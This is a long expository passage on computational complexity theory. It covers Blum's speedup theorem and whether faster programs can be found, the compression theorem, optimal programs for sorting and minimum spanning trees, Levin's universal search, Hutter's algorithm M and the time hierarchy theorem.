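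The function f that Hartmanis and Hopcroft constructed does not have this stronger property. One program for f uses at most h(n − 1) squares. Suppose some program j for f used S(n) squares, with S(S(n)) ≤ h(n − 1) for all large n. We know S(n) is at least h(n − j) for large n, so S(S(n)) is at least h(h(n − j) − j). But h(n − j) − j eventually exceeds n − 1, which is a contradiction. Meyer and Fischer's theorem therefore needs a different function.

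Its construction still uses a list of complexity bounds, each lower than the one before. Van Emde Boas calls such a list a complexity sequence for f if, for every bound on the list, some program for f stays within it almost everywhere, and, for every program for f, some bound on the list is no higher than the program's own complexity. The bounds h(n − 1), h(n − 2), h(n − 3), ... form a complexity sequence for the function in the proof above. A function has r-speedup if each bound on its list is at least r of the next. It has speedup by an operator if each bound is at least the operator applied to the next, provided the operator gives larger results for larger functions. The difficult part is finding a function f with the required list.

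Meyer and Fischer also bounded the memory that Turing machines need to compute such functions. Let R be a fast-growing function that is not much harder to compute than its size suggests. Van Emde Boas reports that for some function f, every program needs at least R(n) squares of tape for all but finitely many n, but some program needs no more than the number we get by starting from n and applying R n times in a row. Between these two bounds, any program for f that uses T(n) squares can be replaced by one that uses S(n) squares, where S(S(n)) ≤ T(n).

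### A proof without self-reference

Proving the result by way of memory leaves it unclear how much time f takes, since R gives only a crude comparison. A direct proof for time has to deal with a circular dependency. If a program for f leaves out programs 1 to k, the total time of all its simulations has to be well below the limit for program k. But that time depends on the limits for programs k + 1, k + 2 and so on, which have to satisfy the same condition.

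Most proofs avoid the circularity by using Kleene's recursion theorem (also called the fixed-point theorem). It states that any computable method of changing programs turns some program into another that computes the same function. This lets a program refer to its own text, and therefore to its own running time. Young's *Easy constructions in complexity theory* (1973) simplified the argument so that it uses the recursion theorem only in the most transparent ways, and this proof extends directly to operators.

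Asperti, in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, managed without it by noticing that the limits need not depend on the exact running time. An upper bound is enough, and we can write one down in advance. Let H(k, n) be a bound on the cost, at input n, of a program that leaves out all programs numbered below k. Such a program has to simulate at most n − k programs on at most n − k inputs each. Let U(n, s) be the greatest cost of simulating any of these programs, on any of these inputs, with a limit of s. The limit for program i at input n is r(H(i + 1, n)), and H is as follows:

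- H(k, n) = 1 if n ≤ k;
- H(k, n) = (n − k)² × U(n, r(H(k + 1, n))) if n > k.

The construction is not circular, because computing H(k, n) requires only H(k + 1, n), which requires H(k + 2, n), and so on until k reaches n. For example, H(3, 5) depends on H(4, 5), which depends on H(5, 5), which is 1. A program i for f must take more than r(H(i + 1, n)) steps, since otherwise the construction would have cancelled it. The program that leaves out everything up to i takes at most H(i + 1, n) steps, apart from a constant factor.

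Asperti also cancels programs differently. If several are under their limits at the same input, the construction cancels them all and makes f(n) greater than all their answers. This avoids the delay in the example, where program 3 had to wait for a later input.

This version shows that functions without a fastest program are less unusual than Blum's proof might suggest. If r is primitive recursive, f is too. A function is primitive recursive if we can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop begins, and nearly all the functions of ordinary arithmetic are primitive recursive. We can't use the recursion theorem for them, because no primitive recursive program can run every other primitive recursive program.

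Asperti wrote the proof in Matita, a program that checks each logical step. Matita checked a slightly weaker result, the pseudo-speedup theorem, in which the faster program may give wrong answers on finitely many inputs. The proof also relies on axioms about the computing resources needed for operations such as adding two numbers or simulating a program. Asperti left verifying these axioms on a particular machine to later work. They are reasonable assumptions, and the theorem had been proved by other means decades earlier, so they are no reason to doubt it.

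The remaining step is to correct the finitely many wrong answers with a table. This is easy in ordinary mathematics, but Matita is built on constructive logic, in which a proof that something exists must give a way to produce it. Asperti could not find a constructive proof of the full theorem, because the argument gives no way to produce the table. Complexitylib, a more recent large library of computer-checked results about concrete Turing machines, contains proofs of many well-known theorems on computing time, but Blum's is not on its list of main results.

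### No intrinsic running time

Meyer and Fischer point out that we cannot define the complexity of a function with r-speedup as the running time of its fastest program. We also can't settle for a program that has no r-faster alternative, because every program for such a function has one. Hartmanis and Hopcroft conclude that some functions have "no intrinsic minimal complexity", and since the theorem holds for time, these functions have no intrinsic running time.

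A yes-or-no function with no fastest program still has a lower boundary on its cost, which Levin describes using a measure close to running time. He calls a cost t constructible if a program can compute t(n) at a cost of no more than about t(n). For every computable yes-or-no function P, there is a computable boundary b such that some program computes P at cost t exactly when t is constructible and at least b, up to a constant factor. If P has a large speedup, b is not constructible, so no program for P has b as its cost, although programs can go below any constructible cost above b.

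The task reading of the claim about step limits therefore fails for these functions, but they can still have lower bounds that hold for every program. With r(m) = 2^m, every program for the function f that Hartmanis and Hopcroft constructed needs at least h(n − i) squares, where i is the program's number. Whatever i is, this eventually exceeds 2^n, because h grows like a tower of twos. So every program for f needs at least 2^n squares on all but finitely many inputs. For this reason, Hartmanis and Hopcroft classify functions by whether some program stays within a given bound, a question that has a definite answer even when no program is best.

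## Can the faster programs be found?

The linear speedup theorem provides a method for building the faster program. Given a program and a block size, a designer can write out the packed machine rule by rule. Hartmanis and Hopcroft note that small speedups like this one can be effective, meaning that some procedure turns each program into a faster one, but that large speedups never are. Blum's theorem establishes that a much faster program exists but does not identify it. This matters to anyone who sets a limit on steps, because a faster program undermines the limit only if somebody can obtain it.

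### Predicting cancellations

The faster program in the proof leaves out the first k programs on the list, so its table has to cover the inputs up to some v after which the construction cancels none of those k programs. Van Emde Boas found that newcomers often believe the proof constructs this program, when it only shows that such a table exists.

We can run the construction and watch. If it cancels program 5 at input 1,000, we will find out. If it never cancels program 5, we could wait forever without learning that. No cleverer method works in every case, because it would also solve the halting problem. To see this, take any program M and write a new program that does the following on input n:

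1. Run M for n steps.
2. If M has halted by then, answer 0.
3. Otherwise, keep using more tape squares forever.

Suppose this new program is number i on the list. If M never halts, program i never halts either, so the construction never cancels it. If M halts after s steps, program i halts on every input from s upwards and uses few squares. Its limit, h(n − i), grows like a tower of twos, so program i stays under its limit on all large inputs, and the construction eventually cancels it. So the construction cancels program i exactly when M halts. If a procedure could predict cancellations, we could use it to decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

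We can't even compute an upper bound on v from k. If we could, we would run the construction up to that bound and see which of the first k programs it had cancelled. It would never cancel the others, so we would again have solved the halting problem.

### One correct program in a finite set

The only missing information is the number of programs among the first k that the construction will ever cancel. As van Emde Boas points out, the new program may be slow on finitely many inputs, so it can compute the early values of f instead of storing them. It follows the whole construction, counts the cancellations among the first k programs, and stops simulating those programs once the count reaches the stored number. The right number lies between 0 and k, so we can write down k + 1 candidate programs and be certain that one of them is correct and fast.

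Van Emde Boas's version of the construction, like Asperti's, can cancel several programs at the same input. If a candidate leaves out a program too early, its value for f can be wrong only at the input where the construction would have cancelled that program. Each candidate therefore gives at most k wrong values.

In the earlier example with three made-up programs, program 1 never halts, and programs 2 and 3 are both under their limits for the first time at input 6. With k = 3, the candidates behave like this:

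| Stored number | When it leaves out programs 1 to 3 | Wrong values | Faster on large inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | from the start | f(6) | yes |
| 1 or 2 | after input 6 | none | yes |
| 3 | never | none | no |

The last candidate waits forever for the construction to cancel program 1. Van Emde Boas describes the candidates as about equally efficient, but one whose number is too high is less efficient, because it never drops the slow simulations. To choose 2 rather than 3, we have to know that program 1 never halts, and we know that here only because we made the program up.

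The finite set can be enormous. To beat program i, we need k = i + 1, and a program that takes 1,000 binary digits to write down may have a number near 2^1000. The stored number would then also have about 1,000 binary digits. Someone who picked a candidate at random would have at least a one in k + 1 chance of getting a correct and much faster program, but no general way to confirm it.

### Running a whole list at once

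Blum showed in 1967 that there is a general obstacle to getting around the missing number with a different construction. A list of programs is computably enumerable if some program can produce its members one after another. For every sufficiently large r, if f has r-speedup, then no computably enumerable list of programs for f contains an r-faster program for each program that computes f.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove this for memory. Given a list of programs that all compute f, they build a new program, Q, which works like this on input n:

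1. Mark off two squares of tape.
2. Produce as much of the list as fits into half of the marked squares.
3. Run each of the listed programs found so far on input n, stopping it if it tries to use more than the marked squares.
4. If one of them halts, give its answer. Otherwise, mark off two more squares and go back to step 2.

Q computes f whichever program halts first, because every program on the list computes f. Let p be any program on the list, and let L(n) be the number of squares it uses. Listing the programs up to p takes a fixed number of squares. Imitating p takes at most C × L(n) squares, where C depends on p but not on n. Every program for f needs more and more squares as n grows, so for large n, C × L(n) exceeds the fixed number, and Q uses at most C × L(n) + 2 squares.

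Suppose p were r-faster than Q, with r(m) = 2^m. Then 2^L(n) would be at most C × L(n) + 2 for all large n, which is impossible because the exponential eventually exceeds any multiple of L(n). So no program on the list is r-faster than Q, although one exists outside the list because f has r-speedup.

For running time, Q can instead divide its steps among the programs on the list, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The tenth program then runs 1,024 times slower than it would alone, not counting the extra steps needed to imitate it, but this factor does not grow with n. The argument does not contradict the speedup theorem, because no program can list all the programs that compute a given function.

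This result doesn't quite prove that speedup is not effective, though Blum at first thought it did. Suppose a procedure could turn every program for f into an r-faster one. We could start with one program and apply the procedure repeatedly to get an endless list. The program Q for that list would be about as fast as every program on it. But we could then apply the procedure to Q to get a still faster program, which need not be on the list, so there is no contradiction.

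Blum (1971), in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, admitted the mistake and correctly proved that, for large enough r, no procedure turns every program for f into an r-faster program for f, whichever computable function f is. The proof needs more than a program that applies the supposed procedure to its own text and runs the result. Such a program would take hardly longer than its "faster" replacement, but this is a contradiction only if the program computes f, which nothing guarantees. The procedure only has to work on programs for f. Van Emde Boas reports that Blum used an argument specific to Turing machines, and that Schnorr later found a proof for all complexity measures.

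Blum's result also explains why Asperti could not find a constructive proof of the full speedup theorem. Such a proof would have to supply a procedure that does not exist for large r.

### Faster programs without a proof of correctness

Someone who replaces a program usually wants a proof that the new one does the same job. Such proofs can be written in a fixed formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a program to check proofs in it, such as the usual axioms of set theory. Given one program e that defines f, another program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and list every program p proved to compute the same function as e. If the system proves only true statements, every program on this list computes f.

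The list is computably enumerable, so the parallel-running argument applies to it and gives a program Q for f that has no r-faster replacement on the list. The system therefore cannot prove the correctness of any program that is r-faster than Q, even though infinitely many such programs exist. Adding true axioms may lengthen the list, but the same argument applies to the longer list. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs without a proof of correctness.

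Q need not be provably correct itself, so we cannot conclude from it that some program is the best of the provably correct ones. We trust Q because we trust the system's proofs, but the system may be unable to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. Two programs are provably equivalent if the system can prove that they compute the same function. *Optimization among provably equivalent programs* (Young, 1977) gives a procedure that turns any program into another program for the same function. No program provably equivalent to the new one can beat it by more than a fixed computable overhead.

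Young also proved that a procedure can find the faster programs in some cases. A program is provably total if the system can prove that it halts on every input. For any function and any r that both have provably total programs, there is a program e for the function such that every program provably equivalent to e has an r-faster one, also provably equivalent to e. The procedure finds these faster programs, and the system can prove that they are faster. *Provable Conditions in Computational Complexity Theory* (Sachse-Åkerlind, 1983) restates both results and adds the restriction to provably total programs, since Young's proof seemed to work only for those.

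This applies even to the function that is 0 on every input, whose best program simply answers 0. Someone who defined the function by one of Young's peculiar programs could keep finding provably correct speedups forever without ever being able to prove that the obvious program is correct. Sachse-Åkerlind concludes that results about a function's complexity should refer to the program that defines it. An endless series of provable speedups does not show that the function lacks a best program, since the series can come from an awkward definition.

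### The price in length

For the function in van Emde Boas's proof, we can at least compute an upper bound on the length of a faster program. Given program i, we write out all the candidates for k = i + 1 and measure the longest. One of the candidates is correct and r-faster, and it can be no longer than that.

*On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups* (Helm and Young, 1971) proves that other functions allow no such estimate. For these functions, the program length needed for a large speedup can exceed any computable bound based on the original program's length. For example, some program of length m has no sufficiently fast replacement of length 2^m or less. The same is true if we replace 2^m with a tower of m twos or any other computable function of m.

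Van Emde Boas gives the exact condition that, for all but finitely many n, the replacement must take no more steps on input n + 1 than the original takes on input n. If the replacement's number of steps on each input is 2 to the power of its number on the previous input, this means it takes at most the logarithm of the original's number of steps on the same input. He knew of no convincing proof that the lengths could be unbounded for ordinary r-speedup alone. An earlier attempt by Constable and Hartmanis seemed to him incomplete, and Helm and Young had used functions with a stronger kind of speedup.

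A faster program can also be made shorter if it is allowed to be slow on more inputs. If it stores the full table, it is fast on practically every input, but we cannot predict how long the table will be. Storing only the number of cancellations keeps the program short, but it stays slow up to an input that we cannot predict. Van Emde Boas reports a theorem of Schnorr (1973) that this trade-off is unavoidable. For any sufficiently large r and any function f with r-speedup, no computable function h guarantees that every program i for f has an r-faster replacement that comes before number h(i) on the list and fails to give the promised speedup on at most h(i) inputs.

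Van Emde Boas also discusses the common objection to Blum's theorem that a program is worthless in practice if it becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10^1000. We could instead ask for a program with few slow inputs, but by Schnorr's theorem we then have no general guarantee that it will be short enough to write down.

Bridges (1994), in *On recursive bounds for the exceptional values in speed-up*, asked whether we can compute a point beyond which the faster program is faster on every input. We can if we already have the faster program, but not from the original program alone.

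### Accepting wrong answers

All these obstacles concern programs that are correct on every input. If we accept finitely many wrong answers, the recipe for van Emde Boas's function is simple. To get a program that is r-faster than program i, we leave out programs 1 to i + 1 from the start and store nothing. The new program is wrong on at most i + 1 inputs.

Blum's 1971 paper contains a much more general result of this kind. For every sufficiently large increasing r, there is a procedure that works on any computable function whose programs all have r-faster replacements that are wrong on at most finitely many inputs. These functions include every function with r-speedup. Given a program for such a function, the procedure produces one of these replacements.

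As van Emde Boas describes it, the new program looks for a faster program while it runs, and makes only finitely many mistakes before it finds one. It can search by going through pairs of a program q and a number b. Each pair is a guess that, on all inputs beyond b, q agrees with the old program and is r-faster. A false guess fails at some input, and the search will eventually reach that input and move on to the next pair. At least one guess is true, so the search eventually stays on one pair. From then on the new program uses the same q, which is wrong on at most finitely many inputs. The new program has to spread the tests thinly over many inputs so that they don't use up the time saved.

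No procedure can also find, for every program, the point where the mistakes stop. If one could, we could use the old program to compute the correct answers up to that point and put them in a table. With this table, the new program would be correct everywhere and still r-faster on all but finitely many inputs. We would then have a procedure for finding correct faster programs, which Blum proved cannot exist for large r.

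An agent that tolerates errors can therefore get speedups that an agent insisting on correct answers has no general way to find. It can also apply the procedure again to the new program, and the total number of wrong answers stays finite. A step limit that relied on faster programs being hard to find would be weaker against such an agent.

How useful this is depends on how much harm a mistake does. "Finitely many" is a weak guarantee for an agent that will only answer a million questions, because all million answers could be wrong. The bound of i + 1 for van Emde Boas's function is little better if i is near 2^1000. The agent could check each answer against the old program, but that would take all the steps it was trying to save.

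## Which problems do have a best program?

Blum's 1967 paper also contains a theorem with the opposite conclusion, later called the compression theorem. It gives functions that take as long to compute as we like and still have a nearly fastest program. Lynch, Meyer and Fischer (1976), in *Relativization of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, extended it to programs that can consult an outside source of answers, with a proof almost identical to Blum's.

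The theorem starts from a cost limit t, such as t(n) = 2^n. The limit has to be honest, which means that some program computes t(n) at a cost not much greater than t(n) itself. The limit 2^n is honest because a program can write it in binary as a one followed by n zeroes. For every honest t, there is a yes-or-no function f with two properties:

- Every program for f costs more than t(n) on all but finitely many inputs.
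- Some program for f costs at most g(n, t(n)) on all but finitely many inputs, where the overhead g is the same for all equally honest limits.

The construction resembles the one for the speedup theorem, except that every program has the same limit, t(n). It eventually cancels every program that stays within this limit on infinitely many inputs, so no such program computes f.

In the speedup construction, program i had the limit h(n − i), so leaving out the first few programs removed by far the longest simulations. Here all the programs have the same limit, so a program that leaves out the first five at input 1,000 still has to simulate the other 995 and saves only half a per cent of the work.

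We can estimate the overhead for t(n) = 2^n on multitape machines. Hartmanis and Hopcroft cite a method by which a two-tape machine imitates t steps of any multitape machine in about t log t steps, times a constant that depends on the machine imitated. If we ignore these constants, simulating n programs for 2^n steps each takes about n² × 2^n steps, and going back over all the earlier inputs at most doubles this. At n = 1,000, the total is about two million times the lower bound of 2^1000. This margin is small compared with the speedup possible for a function with r-speedup for r(m) = 2^m, which allows a reduction from 2^1000 steps to 1,000.

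Functions with a nearly quickest program exist at every level of difficulty. For any computable function, some program's running time exceeds it, and running times are honest because we can compute one by running the program and counting its steps. So Blum's other functions lack a best program because of the steeply falling limits in their construction, not because they are extremely difficult.

### Sorting

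The functions in the compression theorem are as artificial as those in the speedup theorem, but some everyday tasks have best programs too. Van Emde Boas gives sorting as an example. He calls a program R-optimal if, compared with any other program for the same function, its complexity is at most R(S) on all but finitely many inputs, where S is the other program's complexity. On Turing machines, R has to allow for linear speedup. If R(m) grows faster than every fixed multiple of m, a program that sorts n arbitrary numbers in time proportional to n log n is R-optimal.

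The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose the numbers are all different and a program can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. Three numbers can be in six orders. Two comparisons can give at most four series of answers, so at least two of the six orders give the same series. The program then rearranges the numbers the same way for both orders, and the result is wrong for one of them. Two comparisons are therefore not always enough to sort three numbers.

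There are n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 possible orders of n numbers, and k comparisons can give at most 2^k different series of answers. A correct sorting program therefore needs 2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂ n!. At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or more, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2), and k is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2), which grows like n log n.

Merge sort comes close to the bound. It splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the two sorted halves by repeatedly comparing their smallest remaining numbers. Merging takes fewer than n comparisons at each level of halving, and there are about log₂ n levels.

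| Numbers to sort | Lower bound for every program | Most comparisons merge sort makes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 8,977 |
| 1,000,000 | 18,488,885 | 18,951,425 |

Unlike the bounds in Blum's theorems, this one holds for each n, with no exceptions. It applies even to a program written specially for lists of 1,000 numbers. A table of ready-made answers doesn't help, because the program still has to use comparisons to find out which answer applies. So for sorting by comparisons, the ceiling reading of the claim about step limits is correct. No program, including those nobody has written yet, can sort every list of 1,000 numbers with only 8,529 comparisons.

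This limit no longer applies if programs can do more than compare. Suppose we have a million different whole numbers, all below ten million. A program on a random-access machine can sort them by marking each number in a table with ten million places and then reading through the table in order. This takes about 11 million table operations and no comparisons between the numbers.

### An optimal program of unknown speed

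For another natural problem, a program was provably the best, up to a constant factor, long before anyone knew its running time. The problem is to find the cheapest set of roads that connects n towns, given m possible roads between them, each with a price. Such a set is called a minimum spanning tree. Programs may again use the prices only by comparing them.

*Find a deterministic linear-time comparison-based MST algorithm*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the history. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle published a method whose running time is proportional to m × α(m, n). The function α is the inverse Ackermann function, which grows without limit but so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. Two years later, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a program and proved it optimal up to a constant factor, but they could not determine its running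 time.

Their program divides the network into very small pieces. To solve a piece, it needs a plan that fixes which two prices to compare next after each series of answers. A small piece has only finitely many possible plans, so the program tries them all and keeps one that needs the fewest comparisons in the worst case. The pieces are so small that this search adds little to the running time, and known methods handle the rest of the network. Pettie and Ramachandran proved that the whole program takes at most a constant times T*(m, n) steps, where T*(m, n) is the number of comparisons that the best possible program needs in the worst case. They did not need to know T*, because the program finds the best plans itself.

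For 24 years, theorists knew only that T* was between m and m × α(m, n), up to constant factors. Programs that make random choices had taken time proportional to m on average since 1995, but nobody could show that programs without random choices could match them. The list still included the problem as open in August 2026. That November, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Song, 2026) presented a program without random choices that always takes time proportional to m. Pettie and Ramachandran's program can be slower than Song's by at most a constant factor, so it also takes time proportional to m.

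*Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) bounds the constant. For every sufficiently large m, some network with m roads requires more than 1.641m comparisons, while a program by Zadeh always makes fewer than 5.824m. Zadeh proved the lower bound by counting the possible answers, as for sorting, and also the different series of comparisons that a program needs to reach the same tree. Counting answers alone would give a lower bound of less than 0.971m for some of the networks that require more than 1.641m comparisons, because they have fewer than 2^(0.971m) spanning trees.

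The practical uncertainty before 2026 was small, since α is at most 4. But proving that a program is optimal did not establish what step limit it needed, which took a separate proof.

### Levin's universal search

Pettie and Ramachandran's program searches through small plans. In 1973, Levin had published a method that searches through all programs. It works for problems whose answers are easy to check. Factoring is one of these, because it may be very hard to find two numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number, but anyone who proposes two factors can quickly multiply them. Marcus Hutter describes Levin's method in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*:

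1. Run all programs side by side, giving each program of l bits a share of 2^(−l) of the steps.
2. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it.
3. Stop at the first correct answer.

A one-bit program would get half of the steps, a two-bit program a quarter, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. There are 2^l strings of l bits, so if every string counted as a program, the programs of any single length would use up all the steps. To prevent this, we write programs in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The shares then add up to at most one.

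Suppose a program p of l bits finds a correct answer in T steps, including the steps for checking it. By the time the search has taken 2^l × T steps in total, it has spent T steps on p, so it has found either p's answer or another correct one. For a 20-bit program, the factor 2^l is 1,048,576, however large the input is.

Levin search is therefore an optimal factoring program, up to a constant factor. Whatever the fastest way to factor numbers is, Levin search is slower by at most a factor that does not grow with the number being factored. As with the spanning tree program, we can write it down without knowing how fast it is.

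The constant factor is the difficulty:

| Length of p | Factor | Time to match one second of p's work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 × 10^12 | about 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 4 × 10^22 years |

A 100-bit program has only about 12 characters, at eight bits per character. Hutter nevertheless points out that researchers have successfully used Levin search on rather difficult machine-learning problems.

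The choice of schedule matters less than one might expect. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi describe a version called SIMPLE, which lists all programs and gives each one half as many steps as the one before. Another version, SEARCH, works in phases and gives shorter programs more time in each phase. Li and Vitányi suggested that SIMPLE was worse for programs far down the list. Hutter replied that SEARCH is a program on SIMPLE's list, so SIMPLE is slower than SEARCH by at most a large fixed factor.

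A failed Levin search is also informative. If it runs for a trillion steps without success, then no 20-bit program can find and check an answer in about 950,000 steps, because the search would have found that answer. People who set limits on computing steps want this kind of ceiling, but it covers only very short programs. A 40-bit program gets less than one of the trillion steps, so the failed search gives no information about programs that long or longer.

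### Why checking prevents a large speedup

Blum's program Q, which runs a list of programs at once, could use only lists of programs that all compute f, and no such list contains every program for f. Levin search can run every program, because it checks each answer and rejects the wrong ones. So a problem whose answers can be checked quickly cannot have a large speedup. Suppose a program q of l bits finds an answer in S steps, and checking the answer takes no longer than finding it. Levin search then needs at most 2^l × 2S steps. Since l is fixed, q cannot be r-faster than Levin search for r(m) = 2^m if S keeps growing. No program on Q's list is r-faster than Q for the same reason.

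So for the functions in Blum's theorem, there is also no general way to confirm a proposed value of f(n) much faster than by computing it.

The method also doesn't work for many ordinary problems. The answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit, which normally gives us nothing to check. If the question is whether two numbers with a certain property exist, we can check a pair that a program has found, but the search never ends if there is no such pair. For other problems, including matrix multiplication, the known ways of checking an answer with certainty take about as long as computing it.

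### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm uses proofs about programs instead of checks on their answers. This extends it to every well-defined function, and it also removes the factor of 2^l from the main part of the running time. The algorithm, which he calls M, starts with an input x and any program p* for the function, however slow. It then runs three processes side by side:

- **Process A** gets 10 per cent of the steps. It goes through all the proofs in a fixed formal system, in order of length. Some proofs end with the statement that a program p computes the same function as p* and that a second program, t, always gives an upper bound on p's running time. Whenever A comes to such a proof, it adds the pair (p, t) to a list.
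- **Process B** gets another 10 per cent. It computes the bound t(x) for every pair on the list, running all these computations at once. If p and t have l bits together, their computation gets a share of 2^(−l) of B's steps. B keeps a record of the program with the lowest bound so far.
- **Process C** gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program that B has on record, which at first is p* itself, for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each round starts from the beginning with the latest choice of program. When the program finishes, C gives its answer and M stops.

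Hutter proved that for every p and t with such a proof, M takes at most 5·t(x) + d·(time to compute t(x)) + c steps. The constants d and c depend on p, t and the proof, but not on the input.

For example, suppose a program p takes at most 7n² steps on inputs of size n, and p* takes 2^n. Calculating the number 7n² takes far fewer than 7n² steps, so the second term becomes negligible for long inputs, and so does c. M then takes at most slightly more than 35n² steps, without being given p.

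The factor of 5 comes from process C. Suppose B has already chosen p, and let k be the first power of two greater than t(x), so that k is at most 2·t(x). C finishes by the end of the round with k steps. The rounds through that one take 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + k steps, which is less than 2k and therefore less than 4·t(x). C gets four of every five steps, so M takes fewer than 5·t(x) steps in total.

The other two terms cover the time spent finding p. If the shortest suitable proof has L bits, there are fewer than 2^(L+1) proofs of that length or less. Checking a proof takes about L² steps, up to a constant factor, and A gets one step in ten, so A reaches the right proof within about 10 × 2^(L+1) × L² steps. B then needs 10 × 2^l times as many steps as it takes to compute t(x) alone. When B finishes, C may be in the middle of a long round with a slower program, and Hutter showed that waiting for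 a suitable round multiplies these step counts by at most four. So d = 40 × 2^l, and c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L².

If nobody has a bound that is easy to compute, t can run p and count its steps. Computing t(x) then takes as long as p does, so M takes up to (5 + d) times as long as p, plus c. Like Levin search, M then has an enormous factor in front of the running time.

### How M avoids Blum's theorem

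Hutter's bound guarantees that M is nearly as fast as any other program for the same function, but only if process A can find a proof for that program. M is therefore consistent with Blum's theorem. If the function has r-speedup with r(m) = 2^m, some programs are r-faster than M, but, as with Blum's program Q, the formal system cannot prove that any of them is correct.

M is also compatible with the programs Young constructed, each of which has an endless series of faster replacements, all provably correct. If p* is one of these programs, no replacement in its series beats M by more than a constant factor, but the constants grow without limit along the series. M is not in the series, because the formal system cannot prove that M is correct. Van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that such a proof would establish the system's consistency, which Gödel showed the system cannot prove.

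Hutter also concluded that if M is given the shortest program provably equivalent to p* as its starting program, the combined program is nearly as short as possible, because M adds only a fixed number of instructions. The combined program is also as fast as any provably correct program, up to the constants in the bound. Among provably correct programs, a longer program can therefore save a constant factor or a fixed number of steps, but it cannot make the running time grow more slowly. For the functions of Helm and Young, by contrast, the faster programs can be longer than any computable estimate.

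### What M is worth under a real budget

Suppose the shortest suitable proof has 1,000 bits. Then 40 × 2^1001 is about 8.6 × 10^302, and c is even larger because checking each proof also takes time. Most of this is real waiting time, not slack in the estimate. If process A tries every string of bits in order of length, it must reject about 2^1000 shorter strings before reaching the first one of 1,000 bits. Because A gets only one step in ten, this alone takes more than 10^302 steps. 1,000 bits is only 125 characters, far less than a formal proof about a program of any complexity would normally need.

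For comparison, a computer that had performed 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 by now. Process A would have received a tenth of those steps. Even if it needed only one step per string, it would still be working on strings of about 115 bits, or 14 characters.

A proof that short is unlikely to be of any use, so within any practical number of steps B finds no replacement for p*, and C just runs p* with repeated restarts. If p* takes T steps, the unsuccessful rounds take between T and 2T steps in total, and the last round takes T. Since C gets only 80 per cent of the steps, Hutter's algorithm M then needs between 2.5 and 3.75 times as many steps as p*, the program it is supposed to improve.

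If M has to work on many inputs, process A can carry on from where it stopped, so M spends the time c only once, but even that is too long. Hutter suggested replacing the blind search with a more capable theorem prover, which could make c much smaller. However, anyone who has found the proof knows which program it is about and can run that program without M.

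## Does a larger step budget always allow more to be computed?

A sufficiently larger budget allows more to be computed, provided a program can keep track of the budget while it runs. This is the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns first proved in 1965 and Hennie and Stearns sharpened a year later. But some budgets that nobody would set in practice can be raised exponentially without allowing any new function to be computed.

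### The time hierarchy theorem

A budget here is a function of n, the size of the input. Let t be a smaller budget and T a larger one, both for multitape Turing machines. Hartmanis and Hopcroft give two conditions:

1. T(n) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of t(n) × log t(n).
2. T is itself a running time, so some multitape machine halts after exactly T(n) steps on every input of size n.

If both hold, programs can solve within T every yes-or-no problem that they can solve within t, and at least one that they can't. For example, let t(n) = n² and T(n) = n³. At n = 1,000, t × log₂ t is about 20 million and T is a billion, and the ratio of T to t × log₂ t keeps growing as n increases. So some problem has a program that takes about n³ steps but none that takes n². The same is true of n^100 and n^101, or any other pair of neighbouring powers.

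The proof is a diagonalization with a clock, like Jones's. The program D takes as input a description of a machine M, followed by a marker and any amount of padding. It simulates M on this whole input and gives the opposite of M's answer, but answers no if the clock runs out first. The clock is the machine that halts after exactly T(n) steps. It runs on separate tapes alongside the simulation, so D stays within T.

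Suppose that M solved the same problem as D in t(n) steps. By Hennie and Stearns's method, D can imitate M in at most c × t(n) × log t(n) + c steps, where c depends on M but not on the padding. With enough padding, this is less than T(n), so D finishes the imitation and gives the opposite answer to M's. For example, if t(n) is n², T(n) is n³ and c is 1,000, an input of 30,000 symbols is long enough. The imitation then takes at most 2.68 × 10^13 steps, and the clock allows 2.7 × 10^13.

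Hartmanis and Hopcroft trace the required increase to two costs, that of imitating a machine and that of stopping it at the limit:

| Resource | Imitating | Stopping | Increase that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, many tapes | a factor of log t | free | more than a factor of log t |
| Time, one tape | a constant factor | a factor of log T | more than a factor of log t |
| Memory | a constant factor | free | more than a constant factor |

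With many tapes, D needs many extra steps to imitate M, because D has a fixed number of tapes and M may have more, perhaps fifty. With one tape, D can carry M's description along with its head, but the same head also has to operate the clock, which takes extra steps. In Jones's one-variable language, imitating the program and running the clock each slow the computation by only a constant factor, so a constant-factor increase in time was enough.

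### Random choices and chains of thought

The theorem also holds for nondeterministic machines, but the proof fails for programs that make random choices and may be wrong with a small probability. If D imitates a machine that answers yes half of the time, D also answers yes half of the time, so it is no longer reliable. No general method can identify the reliable machines in advance. According to *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025), theorists had proved the theorem for such programs only in weakened forms. They had regarded one of these, which requires reliability only on certain inputs, as common knowledge, but He (2025), in *A note on a hierarchy theorem for promise-BPTIME*, found that neither of the usual arguments worked directly and proved it another way.

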